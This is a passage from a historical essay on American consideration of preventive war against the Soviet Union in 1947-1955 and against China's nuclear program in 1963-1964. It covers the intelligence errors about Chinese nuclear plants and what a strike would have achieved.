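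In Fearon's model, by contrast, the declining state can choose when to fight but cannot affect how strong its rival becomes. This assumption matters a great deal. In the invented example from earlier, the rising state's chance of winning a war grew from 20 percent to 60 percent in a year, and its rival did better to fight at once. If a build-up by the declining state holds the later chance to 24 percent, waiting becomes slightly better than fighting (6.04 against 6), before counting what the build-up costs. The declining state therefore only has to keep the balance from shifting too far, even if its rival continues to grow.

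The plan was expensive, and it was dangerous during the build-up because the Soviets might see it coming and act first. Nitze's team admitted both weaknesses but argued that half-measures would be worse.

NSC-68 is also imperfect evidence of what the government thought. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, describes it as a political document as well as a strategy. Nitze later acknowledged that he had wanted to start a campaign to raise defense spending, bringing the total for security to about $50 billion a year, and had left the figure out because other officials would not have agreed to it. Because he was promoting the fourth option, he had an interest in making the other three look bad. On the military question, however, his team reached the same conclusion as Harmon's officers, who were not promoting any such plan.

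Truman received the paper in April 1950 but approved it only after North Korea invaded the South in June. The defense budget then roughly tripled. The stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to 1,169 in 1953, by the Department of Energy's count.

### Eisenhower and the cost of waiting

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, inherited a much stronger force than Truman had in 1949, along with its cost. According to Holloway, he thought defense spending had grown large enough to damage the economy. The build-up had been the main alternative to war, so doubts about whether the country could afford it for decades reopened the question of preventive war, which NSC-68 had tried to settle.

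That summer his administration ran Project Solarium, an exercise in which separate teams worked out rival strategies toward the Soviet Union. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) summarized the results for the council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. One team assumed that time could work in favor of the free world, and anyone who accepted that had no reason to fight early.

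In 1953 Eisenhower was not sure whether to rule out preventive war. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb that August. On 8 September he wrote a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about what it would mean to keep enough weapons to deter such an enemy indefinitely. He thought the cost would eventually drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In those circumstances, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment".

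The passage shows that Eisenhower found the logic of preventive war worth thinking through, but he was describing a choice that would arise only if deterrence proved unaffordable. Seven weeks later he adopted a policy, known as the New Look, that was meant to make deterrence affordable. It relied more heavily on nuclear weapons and reduced the burden of defense spending. If the policy worked, the condition in his memorandum would never be met.

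Others raised the option of preventive war in 1954. The historian David Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), describes a paper by a study group of the Joint Chiefs suggesting that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the nation's founding principles. A report on the defense of North America by Robert Sprague, a government adviser, listed preventive war as a possible response to the Soviet threat, along with a very strong air defense and conventional forces to match Russia's. Dulles told the Council in July that none of these was open to Britain, according to minutes published by the State Department. His point was that Washington had to take this difference into account, since it could not assume that its closest ally would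 go along.

The formal answer came that December in NSC 5440, a draft of basic policy by the planning board of the National Security Council (1954). The board saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power: an agreement that both sides accepted or large-scale military action. It called starting such action "not an acceptable course either to the U.S. or its major allies". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) had said in May that it was "most unrealistic" to expect an agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security. Together, the two statements implied that the Soviet arsenal would keep growing.

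The board reported that the Soviet Union could already do serious damage to the United States, as NSC-68 had predicted for 1954, and would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. But it thought the United States could always inflict as much damage in return if it protected its bombers. Each side would then be "strongly inhibited" from starting a general war. Nitze's team had proposed to preserve the American advantage until the Soviet system changed, whereas Eisenhower's planners accepted that the advantage would end and expected to live with the result.

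NSC 5440 therefore required the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". The second half of the phrase barred goading the Soviets into firing first. Another passage, in brackets that apparently meant it was not yet agreed, warned that Soviet leaders might start a war themselves if they believed America was bent on one. Eisenhower approved the final version in January 1955 with the ban intact. A later National Security Council report extended the ban to China, ruling out preventive war to reduce "Soviet or Chinese Communist military power".

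### Conscience or cost

Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. One view is that American presidents held back because they and their voters thought such a war wicked. Another is that their moral objections were sincere but did not affect the decision, because the war would have been ruinous anyway.

Moral objections explain the refusal only in a narrow sense. American planners were prepared to kill millions of people in Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked first, so they objected to starting the war, and hardly to the methods they would use in it. Eisenhower himself suggested considering atomic weapons for use in Korea in February 1953, and in March, as Holloway recounts, he and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" around them would somehow have to be destroyed. Six months later he invoked a duty to future generations as a possible reason for war, so his moral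 beliefs could have led him to support preventive war as well as oppose it.

Military risk explains the refusals better than conscience does. In every year from 1947 to 1954 there was a sufficient military reason not to attack. At first the United States had too few bombs to win, and Western Europe was exposed to the Soviet army. By the time the United States had more than a thousand bombs, the Soviets could also strike American cities. The American lead in usable weapons, compared with what the Soviets could do to the United States itself, was probably greatest around 1951 or 1952. If risk alone had mattered, one might expect serious interest from top leaders in those years. In a private journal note of 27 January 1952, while the Korean armistice talks dragged on, Truman imagined giving Moscow a ten-day ultimatum, acknowledged that it meant "all out war", and listed Soviet and Chinese cities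 that would be eliminated. He was concerned more with the fighting in Korea than with the growth of the Soviet arsenal, and he never sent the ultimatum. His restraint is weak evidence for conscience, since Europe was still exposed.

Military obstacles don't fully explain the refusal, because American leaders made little effort to reduce them. A government held back only by a shortage of bombers and divisions could have tried to acquire them during the atomic monopoly, but Truman cut the defense budget. American officials had also been uneasy about the idea as early as 1946, when Hancock worried about the country's moral fiber, three years before Harmon's committee made its calculations. This suggests that an aversion to starting wars kept the government from preparing for preventive war, and that by the time anyone examined the idea closely, the military objections were enough to rule it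 out.

Eisenhower explained his opposition to preventive war at a press conference in August 1954. He described cities in ruins, with many thousands of people dead or mangled, and said, "That isn't preventive war; that is war." When a reporter asked whether his reasons were only military, he said there were also moral and political ones, but he saw no use in going through them because the idea was so unthinkable under current conditions. Neither he nor Truman ever had to decide whether moral objections alone would rule out an attack that didn't leave cities in ruins. In 1963, American officials began to study a raid on a handful of Chinese plants, which seemed to risk far less destruction.

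## How close did the United States come to attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964?

Neither John F. Kennedy nor Lyndon Johnson ordered an attack on China's nuclear plants, and historians have found no sign that either was about to. But American officials sought Soviet help against the Chinese program three times between January 1963 and September 1964. How close the United States came to attacking depends largely on what Kennedy would have done if Moscow had agreed, and historians disagree about that.

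Kennedy had worried about a Chinese bomb from his first months in office. Burr and Richelson quote an adviser who remembered that the president expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna meeting in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

The first proposals in Washington were meant to reduce the prestige China would gain from a nuclear test, and did not involve force. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested helping India to test a bomb before China did, so that a non-communist country would get credit for Asia's first bomb. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, turned this down because he did not want to help nuclear weapons spread. A year later he approved a propaganda campaign to make a Chinese test less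 impressive. One theme was that the program was behind schedule, so that people would ask why the Chinese had taken so long.

### What the Joint Chiefs advised

Kennedy's tone was harsher by January 1963. On January 10, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that Kennedy was thinking about two problems above all, Cuba and China's nuclear program. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable", and he wanted the United States to be ready to take some form of action unless the Chinese agreed to stop their program. McCone admitted that the CIA knew very little for certain about it.

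Twelve days later Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban treaty his government was negotiating with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. But the treaty could stop China only if China obeyed it, and China did not want to join.

Averell Harriman, a diplomat who had dealt with Moscow since Franklin Roosevelt's time, wrote to Kennedy the next day. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reproduces his letter. The Soviets dreaded a nuclear-armed West Germany, and Harriman did not like the prospect either. He proposed an understanding that would keep the bomb from both Germany and China. Once Moscow and Washington had agreed on a test ban, he thought, together they could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". Russell had wanted to use the same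 kind of threat against Moscow.

In February Paul Nitze, who had led the team that wrote NSC-68 and was now an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might persuade or force China to sign a test ban. They replied on 29 April in an answer signed by Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman. According to Burr and Richelson, the options ranged from diplomacy and propaganda to military action. They included sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who had ruled Taiwan since losing the mainland to the Communists, a naval blockade, and a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border. The most forceful options were conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on one selected target. The Chiefs also considered rewards, such as more trade, food aid and membership in international organizations.

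The Chiefs believed American aircraft could destroy the known plants with or without nuclear weapons, but LeMay called overt force "unrealistic". Nitze had asked how to get China to sign a treaty, and a government that signed under bombardment might later break it. The Chiefs also thought China would probably retaliate, perhaps against American allies in Asia, and that the United States might need tactical nuclear weapons to defeat such an attack. They expected to have trouble justifying any of this to the rest of the world.

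The Chiefs wrote that if the United States bombed the plants, Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in. In the simple test for a preventive strike, Soviet consent would have lowered both q, the chance of a wider war, and C, the political cost. The Chiefs doubted that Moscow would consent and thought it might even come to China's aid, but their assessment gave Kennedy's civilian advisers a strong reason to ask the Soviets.

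### Three approaches to Moscow, and two in 1963

Bundy made the first approach over lunch on 17 May 1963, when he proposed to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, a "private and serious exchange of views" about China's nuclear ambitions. Dobrynin talked about Germany instead. The United States was planning a multilateral force, a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, and West Germany and other allies without nuclear weapons would share control of it. Washington saw the force as a way to keep the Germans from wanting their own bomb, but Moscow saw it as a step toward giving them one. Dobrynin said the plan made the Chinese problem no easier for his government, and he would not discuss China further.

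In June Khrushchev agreed to receive an American envoy for test ban talks, and Kennedy chose Harriman. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants at the Pentagon, wrote a paper for the talks called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("CHICOM" was the military's abbreviation for "Chinese Communist"). It described joint steps that would begin with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and end with American and Soviet aircraft bombing a "minimum complex" of Chinese installations. Barber thought the Soviets would never agree unless the United States abandoned or substantially changed the multilateral force. The paper went into the negotiators' briefing book, as Burr (2014) notes in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

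Kennedy heard a similar idea at a White House meeting on 21 June, when he asked how Harriman should handle the subject of China in Moscow. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, replied that if the United States and the Soviet Union could get together, they could handle the Chinese, "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the remark in his journal. Government censors cut it from the official published version, but the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) printed it after a fresh review. A bombing deep in the Chinese interior would have been hard to pass off as an accident, and Foster may not have given the idea much thought.

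Apparently at the same meeting, Kennedy raised the possibility of trading away the multilateral force. Bundy called the force a bargaining point. Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in the plan to drop it, and Kennedy let the matter go. Foster told an interviewer a year later that the president had been willing to sacrifice the force to get Soviet cooperation against China, "if necessary physically". A week or so after the meeting, Kennedy discussed China with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, who suggested sending Beijing a joint note with the Russians. Kennedy told him that once China tested a bomb, the United States would have to resume testing.

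Harriman reached Moscow on 14 July. The next day Kennedy instructed him to impress on Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force would be dangerous to everyone, and to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development.

The Soviets avoided the subject. On 18 July Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had repeatedly brushed aside the idea of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Harriman had been using "to hammer away at China". Harriman thought that if he pressed the point, they would probably bring up the multilateral force and he would have to retreat, so he proposed to play it down.

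On 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialed a treaty banning all but underground tests, Harriman tried again with Khrushchev himself. Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union. He said that a country with nuclear weapons became "more restrained", and that those without them shouted loudest. He also said he could not agree to isolate China while France was refusing to sign the treaty.

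### Why Khrushchev refused

Harriman did not take Khrushchev's remark about France at face value. In the telegram of 18 July, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks also quotes, he argued that Khrushchev wanted the test ban mainly to use against Beijing in their quarrel. If nearly every country signed, Harriman reasoned, China would be alone in refusing to cooperate on an issue that mattered a great deal to poorer nations. Khrushchev may have welcomed China isolating itself by rejecting a popular treaty and still have been unwilling to make a deal with the Americans against China.

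Such a deal would have been dangerous for Khrushchev at home and among other communist governments. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow about communist doctrine, possibly because Harriman was there. The quarrel dismayed some Soviet leaders. According to Burr and Richelson, Khrushchev could not have risked discussing action against a fellow socialist country, and even a rumor that he had would have damaged his standing in the communist movement. The official Chinese news agency was already accusing Washington of seeking Soviet help to keep China from getting the bomb.

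He may also have been less worried than Kennedy. State Department analysts concluded in September 1963 that any genuine Soviet calm about China came mainly from a belief that Beijing was a long way from having strategically significant missiles and warheads. The Soviets had reason to think so, because they had helped start the Chinese program and then withdrawn their support without delivering the sample bomb they had promised.

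It is unclear whether an offer to drop the multilateral force would have changed Khrushchev's mind. Dobrynin's complaints about the force suggest that the Soviets worried more about German nuclear weapons than Chinese ones. But the concession would not have reduced the risk of a leak, and the Soviets could oppose the force without joining a strike on China. Khrushchev could plausibly have wanted the concession and still refused the strike. He did not, however, threaten to defend China. Kennedy had learned that the Soviets would not join him, but almost nothing about how they would respond if the United States bombed the plants alone.

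### Planning without the Soviets

On 31 July, days after Khrushchev had turned Harriman down, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear production plants with conventional weapons. William Bundy, a senior defense official and McGeorge's brother, made the request and called for the "severest impact" and delay. Kennedy may have prompted it, although no one has found an instruction from him. At a press conference on 1 August, he spoke of a "menacing situation" and said he would like to take some steps now to make a nuclear China less likely.

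The Chiefs took more than four months to reply. Burr found that in early November their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, was dissatisfied with an "Operational Air Plan" for China. In mid-December the Chiefs answered that a conventional attack was feasible but would take many sorties, so they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same plants. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that civilian officials ignored the suggestion.

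A contingency plan by itself is weak evidence of intent, as the American war plans of the late 1940s showed. This one is somewhat stronger evidence because a civilian official had asked for an attack specifically on the nuclear program, just after diplomacy failed. Historians have not seen the plan, so they can't tell how many aircraft it required or how long a delay the Chiefs expected.

### The commandos from Taiwan

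The Nationalist government on Taiwan still hoped to retake the mainland, and a Chinese bomb could end that hope. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the security chief and son of President Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington as McCone's guest. At CIA headquarters he discussed airborne raids on China's nuclear plants, then he asked McGeorge Bundy for transport and technical help for a commando operation. Bundy did not want to start a major conflict or push Beijing back toward Moscow. But he told Chiang that the United States was "very interested" in whether they could plan something to delay China's nuclear growth, provided they studied it carefully.

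Kennedy was more skeptical when he met Chiang on 11 September. He asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men to a place as remote as Baotou, where American analysts believed China had a plutonium reactor, and whether the Chinese would shoot the planes down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had told him the day before that the raid was feasible. This probably did not reassure Kennedy, because in 1961 the CIA had landed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's forces quickly defeated them. He told Chiang he wanted no more operations "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals".

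He did not reject the idea, however. A few days later McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study attacks by Nationalist teams. Any operation would need approval from the top of both governments. That autumn a Nationalist pilot, under American direction, tried to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the reactor was running, but the flight failed. Planners wanted to know because they considered a running reactor off limits to attack.

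Some of this thinking reached the public through Stewart Alsop, a columnist with good contacts in the White House. He wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy and his inner circle had agreed in principle to keep China from becoming a nuclear power "by whatever means", and he thought a "few rather small bangs" would be enough. No declassified document records such an agreement, and the Chiefs' call for many sorties suggests that the attack would have been larger than Alsop described.

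On 18 November Taylor sent the other Chiefs a paper on delaying the Chinese program, headed "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO". Kennedy was assassinated four days later, but the planning continued under Johnson. In December the Chiefs proposed that several agencies look for ways to impede the program. William Bundy wasn't sure that anything was "really feasible", but the Pentagon passed the question to McCone. The CIA went on studying sabotage teams at least into early 1964.

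### Johnson's decision

McGeorge Bundy stayed on as national security adviser and remained drawn to using force. Early in 1964, he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson quote the words as "I'm for it" and note that he may have been supporting only more analysis.

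Robert Johnson's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964), a State Department study that drew on several agencies, concluded in April that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify serious political damage or high military risks. Bundy complained that a related paper "defused the issue too much". Rusk nevertheless sent the president a short summary at the end of the month and advised against an attack, except possibly as part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

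By late summer satellite photographs had shown that China was preparing a test site at Lop Nur, in its far west, though the CIA still expected no test before 1965. On 15 September Rusk, McCone, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, met at the State Department. They decided it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the plants if the United States were fighting China for some other reason. They also wanted Rusk to approach Dobrynin soon about a joint warning against testing, or even an agreement to cooperate in "preventive military action". President Johnson approved these decisions the same day.

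The decision ruled out a surprise American attack in peacetime but left two other options open. Burr writes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that the administration had "provisionally" ruled out a strike. Still, officials below the top level noticed a change. When Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, brought up action against the Chinese plants that month, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut.

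It is unclear whether Rusk ever put the question to Dobrynin. His calendar shows two appointments with the ambassador in the following two weeks, but no American record of a talk about China has turned up. Bundy saw Dobrynin on 25 September. He may have hoped for a better reception than in 1963, because Khrushchev had just threatened to use the most modern weapons to defend the Soviet border with China. Dobrynin blamed the quarrel on Mao Zedong's "personal megalomania", but he took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said it would have no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States, and that his government did not care about its psychological effect in Asia.

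That ruled out the second option. On 29 September the State Department announced that China might test a bomb soon, so that a test would be less of a surprise. China tested one on 16 October, and Johnson responded with a calm statement that his staff had drafted well in advance.

### The election and Vietnam

An attack on China in the autumn of 1964 would have badly damaged Johnson's election campaign, because he was running as the candidate of peace. His Republican opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, had a reputation for belligerence, and Johnson had told a reporter that Goldwater and "Red China" must not both get the bomb at the same time.

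But seven weeks before the election, Johnson approved an approach to Moscow that could have led to joint military action. Burr and Richelson suggest that he may have expected the Soviets to refuse, in which case asking carried little risk. He did not reconsider an attack after the election on 3 November. This only partly tests whether the election had held him back, because by then China had exploded a bomb and an attack had become harder to justify.

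The war in Vietnam probably mattered more. Johnson feared that it would grow into a war with China, as the Korean War had, and bombing Chinese territory would clearly risk that. Some of his advisers, though, saw Vietnam as an opportunity to attack the nuclear plants. On 2 November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, so the plants were worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. When Johnson escalated the war in 1965, he deliberately avoided steps that could bring China in, which suggests that he would have been reluctant to use the exception in the September decision. He never had to decide whether it applied, because China did not openly enter the war.

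### Demands for action after the test

Taiwan's leaders were the most alarmed by the test. Chiang Kai-shek had dismissed predictions that it would come so soon. Burr and Richelson summarize an American embassy cable of 24 October that reported his reaction to a CIA briefing. He said no amount of talk could undo the psychological effect on Asians, and he challenged the United States to give him the means to destroy the plants. He wanted to attack before China had missiles or aircraft that could deliver its bombs. Rusk tried to assure the Nationalists that Beijing would be cautious for fear of losing its nuclear facilities. Chiang and his wife repeated their demands in the following months, and Washington offered its usual promises that American nuclear forces would deter China.

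The idea also survived in parts of the American government. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to study how to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In December George Rathjens, an arms control official on its staff, argued that Robert Johnson had underrated the danger. He wrote that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, and that destroying the Chinese plants might discourage other countries from building their own. Gilpatric was interested, but other members opposed an attack, and the committee's January 1965 report did not recommend one. That spring Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, joined naval officers in proposing to sink China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, though China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s.

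### Talk, planning or intent

McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1988 that the discussions of preventive action against China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". That same year, the historian Gordon Chang published the first documentary account of the discussions and reached a very different conclusion, which Burr and Richelson later supported with many more documents.

Bundy was wrong about the planning. The Joint Chiefs produced an air plan at a defense official's request, the CIA and Taiwan set up a group to study raids, and a pilot risked his life to find out whether a reactor could be bombed safely. Bundy had twice raised the question with Dobrynin, so he knew much of this and had some reason to play it down.

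The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had no specific action in mind when he sent Harriman to Khrushchev and was not really pressing for a strike. In support of this view, the instruction left "action" undefined, and Kennedy and Macmillan had recently discussed nothing more violent than a joint note, as far as the minutes show. But the United States did not need Soviet acceptance to send China a note. Kennedy's request that Khrushchev "accept U.S. action" makes more sense if the action might include force, especially since Kennedy had heard Foster talk about bombing less than four weeks earlier.

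Most plausibly, Kennedy wanted to know whether a strike was possible but had not decided to carry one out. His practical questions about the commandos suggest that he took the proposal seriously, and he kept the study going after hearing poor answers. His remark to Macmillan about resuming tests shows that he was also preparing for failure. In October 1963 he was still talking to Gromyko about a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Gromyko conceded only that it would make China's political position "more difficult and delicate".

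When Kennedy died, the United States had an air plan that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs disliked and a plan for a commando raid that might not work, but no Soviet partner. It probably came closest to attacking in July 1963, while Harriman was waiting for Khrushchev's answer. If Khrushchev had said yes, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to bomb China when no civilian in his government had yet studied in detail what the bombing would achieve.

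## What would a strike on China in 1964 have achieved?

From about April 1964, bombing the Chinese plants that American analysts knew about would probably not have prevented China's first nuclear test, although it could have slowed the production of later bombs. The officials who debated an attack did not know this. They thought China was building a plutonium bomb, but it was building one from enriched uranium.

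### Looking for plutonium

The mistake began in December 1960, when the US intelligence agencies presumed in a national intelligence estimate, a formal joint judgment, that China's first bomb would use plutonium. This was a reasonable guess. Burr and Richelson explain that the other nuclear powers had all started with plutonium, that a first bomb needs much less of it than of uranium, and that enriching uranium is laborious. In April 1962, analysts admitted in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) that they had no evidence that China was producing material for either kind of bomb. They still calculated the earliest possible test date by assuming a plutonium bomb.

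In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane from Taiwan photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. Analysts apparently took it for a plutonium plant because it looked like a French one. In July, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) described a small air-cooled reactor there of about 30 megawatts, which could make enough plutonium for one or two crude bombs a year. Analysts believed the reactor could not have started before early 1962, and they allowed a year to irradiate the fuel and another 9 to 12 months to cool it, separate the plutonium and build a device. On that schedule, China could test in early 1964 at the soonest, or in late 1964 or 1965 if it had the usual difficulties.

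In fact, Baotou made nuclear fuel components and uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in producing enriched uranium.

The analysts correctly identified the gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou but badly underestimated its progress. The plant made its first satisfactory batch of bomb-grade uranium in mid-January 1964, but they concluded that it could not do so before 1966, and probably not until 1968 or 1969. They thought bomb-grade uranium would require at least twice the floor area of the main building. Officials at the arms control agency calculated that the building could hold about 1,800 compressor stages and thought China needed 4,000. The plant also seemed to lack power. A nearby hydroelectric station was unfinished, and the latest photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place.

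These two errors supported each other. If Lanzhou was years from working, the first bomb had to contain plutonium, and expecting a plutonium bomb made Lanzhou seem less urgent. Taiwan's intelligence service believed that Lanzhou was already active in 1963, but Burr and Richelson found no sign that anyone in Washington took the report seriously.

### The August estimate and its critics

Satellite photographs taken on 6–9 August 1964 convinced CIA analysts that Lop Nur was a test site that could be ready in about two months. But by then they thought the supposed Baotou reactor had started only in late 1963 or early 1964, so the plutonium could not be ready before mid-1965. It would be odd to prepare a site without a bomb to test there, and the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) suggested that parts of the program were progressing at different speeds.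 The analysts could not rule out a test before the end of the year, but thought it would probably come later.

The estimate was dated 26 August. A week earlier, workers at Jiuquan had assembled the test device, including its nuclear core, to check the design.

Several people thought the CIA was wrong. Two nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told the agency's head of science and technology that its analysts were "screwing up" by assuming plutonium, and he took them to see McCone. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese would put up a test tower unless they planned to use it soon. He had also read an agent's report that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told Mali's leader to expect a test in October. None of the three could prove their case, but the Latters were right about the material and Whiting about the date.

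McCone told America's NATO allies in mid-September that China would test within sixty days, but his analysts took longer to change their minds. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, CIA scientists withdrew their August judgment about plutonium and conceded that a test could occur at any time, though their best guess was still "sometime within the next six to eight months".

American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the explosion. On 20 October Seaborg told the cabinet that the bomb had contained uranium-235, which had surprised the Atomic Energy Commission. Analysts still did not know where the uranium had come from. In *An Assessment of the ChiCom Ability to Produce Nuclear Weapons* (1964), the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency leaned toward Lanzhou as the source but thought the plant probably had too few stages to make fully enriched uranium in the ordinary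 way. In December a U-2 with infrared equipment confirmed that the plant was running.

### Which plants a raid would have hit

The table compares what American officials believed in the spring of 1964 with what later evidence shows.

| Site | What they believed | What it did | Likely target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Made plutonium in a small reactor | Made fuel components and uranium tetrafluoride | Yes |
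| Lanzhou | Unfinished, years from making bomb material | Made bomb-grade uranium from January 1964 | Yes, in an air attack |
| Jiuquan | Not among the known production sites | Made the bomb's nuclear parts and assembled it; a plutonium reactor was under construction | No |
| Institute near Beijing | Did nuclear research | Also made uranium hexafluoride, the gas Lanzhou enriched | Probably not |

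An air attack on both known production sites would have included Lanzhou, the critical plant, partly by luck. A raid on Baotou by commandos from Taiwan, which Kennedy had discussed with Chiang Ching-kuo, would have targeted the wrong plant. It might have disrupted uranium production somewhat, but Lanzhou could apparently still have received gas from the institute near Beijing.

By April 1964 Lanzhou had supplied enough uranium for Jiuquan to make the first nuclear components for the bomb. Bombing Lanzhou after that would have interrupted the supply for later weapons, but China could probably still have tested the bomb it was already building. A raid in the autumn of 1963 could have stopped the first test by destroying Lanzhou before it produced any bomb-grade uranium. But at the time, American analysts thought Baotou was the urgent target and Lanzhou was years from being dangerous.

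### How much would a Chinese bomb matter?

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, asked whether the Chinese bomb was worth attacking. *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (Johnson, 1963) concluded that the bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. Officials from several agencies worked with him and broadly agreed. According to Burr and Richelson, Kennedy probably never saw the study.

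Johnson's main reason was the "great asymmetry" between the two countries. American nuclear forces could destroy China as a functioning state, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. Chinese leaders would therefore be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. Using a RAND study, Johnson calculated that even if China had a hundred weapons and struck first, the American nuclear forces already planned for the Pacific, with some additions, could destroy enough of the remaining Chinese force to end the serious threat to the American position there.

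He thought the weapon's only direct military value to China would be to deter an attack on its territory. Having the weapon might even make Beijing more careful, because exposed bombers and missiles would give the United States another reason to strike the mainland in a major war.

Johnson was more worried about the political effects. He expected China to use the bomb to frighten its neighbors, weaken their ties to Washington and test American commitments with limited military pressure. He proposed reassuring allies, keeping enough conventional forces nearby to respond quickly, and reacting calmly to China's first nuclear test.

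The study repeated the mistakes about Baotou and Lanzhou, but these hardly affected its conclusion, since Johnson's argument applied to an arsenal much larger than either plant could soon supply. His argument depended far more on Chinese leaders being as cautious as he thought. He inferred their caution from their past conduct and from what they stood to lose, which is decent evidence but couldn't rule out a reckless decision. The intelligence agencies also expected Beijing to act rationally, but warned that it might overestimate its strength and embark on "radical new external courses".

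### Ways to attack the plants

*The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, April 1964), the study behind Rusk's advice to the president, sorted the options for an attack mainly by how the United States might justify them. *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Rathjens, 1964) later listed four methods of attack from that study.

American aircraft could put the known plants out of action with conventional bombs, but destroying them completely would take a relatively heavy attack. Taiwan's air force could not do the job itself, and nobody would believe that it had acted without American help. Sabotage by agents inside China was impossible because the United States had none there. The only covert option Johnson took seriously was dropping saboteurs by air from Taiwan. He thought a hundred men might briefly overwhelm the guards at one plant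 and wreck key equipment before Chinese forces killed them. Teams would probably have to attack several plants at once to stop production, because guards elsewhere would be ready after a first raid.

In a June summary of the study, Johnson acknowledged that destroying the plants would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from building one too. It would also deny China the prestige and protection that a bomb could bring.

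But he thought these benefits would be temporary. At best, an attack would shut down the facilities for "perhaps four to five" years. China would probably rebuild them underground with stronger air defenses, and Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. For a more permanent result, the United States would have to destroy the research laboratories and probably kill the scientists and engineers. Analysts could not reliably identify the laboratories from photographs, and such an attack would be even harder to justify.

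The attackers might also miss a plutonium facility. Johnson named two other areas that could contain one, and he doubted that complete photographic coverage of China would settle whether any existed. If China went on making bombs after the raid, the United States would have suffered the political damage of an attack without stopping the program.

Johnson thought China was extremely unlikely to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a conventional raid, even if it had a few bombs by then. He found a conventional Chinese attack on Taiwan more plausible, and this would force Washington to choose between a wider war and abandoning Taiwan's defense. He didn't expect the Soviet Union to strike back over a raid confined to the nuclear plants, although he thought Moscow would never say so in advance.

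The political damage was easier to predict. American officials had been telling Asians that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, and bombing the plants would contradict that message. China could portray the attack as an attempt by a white power to keep other races militarily inferior. Johnson looked for a legal justification in future arms control treaties, but thought China would probably have tested a bomb before anyone could negotiate them. He did not think a Chinese bomb justified these harms and risks.

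### Rathjens's answer

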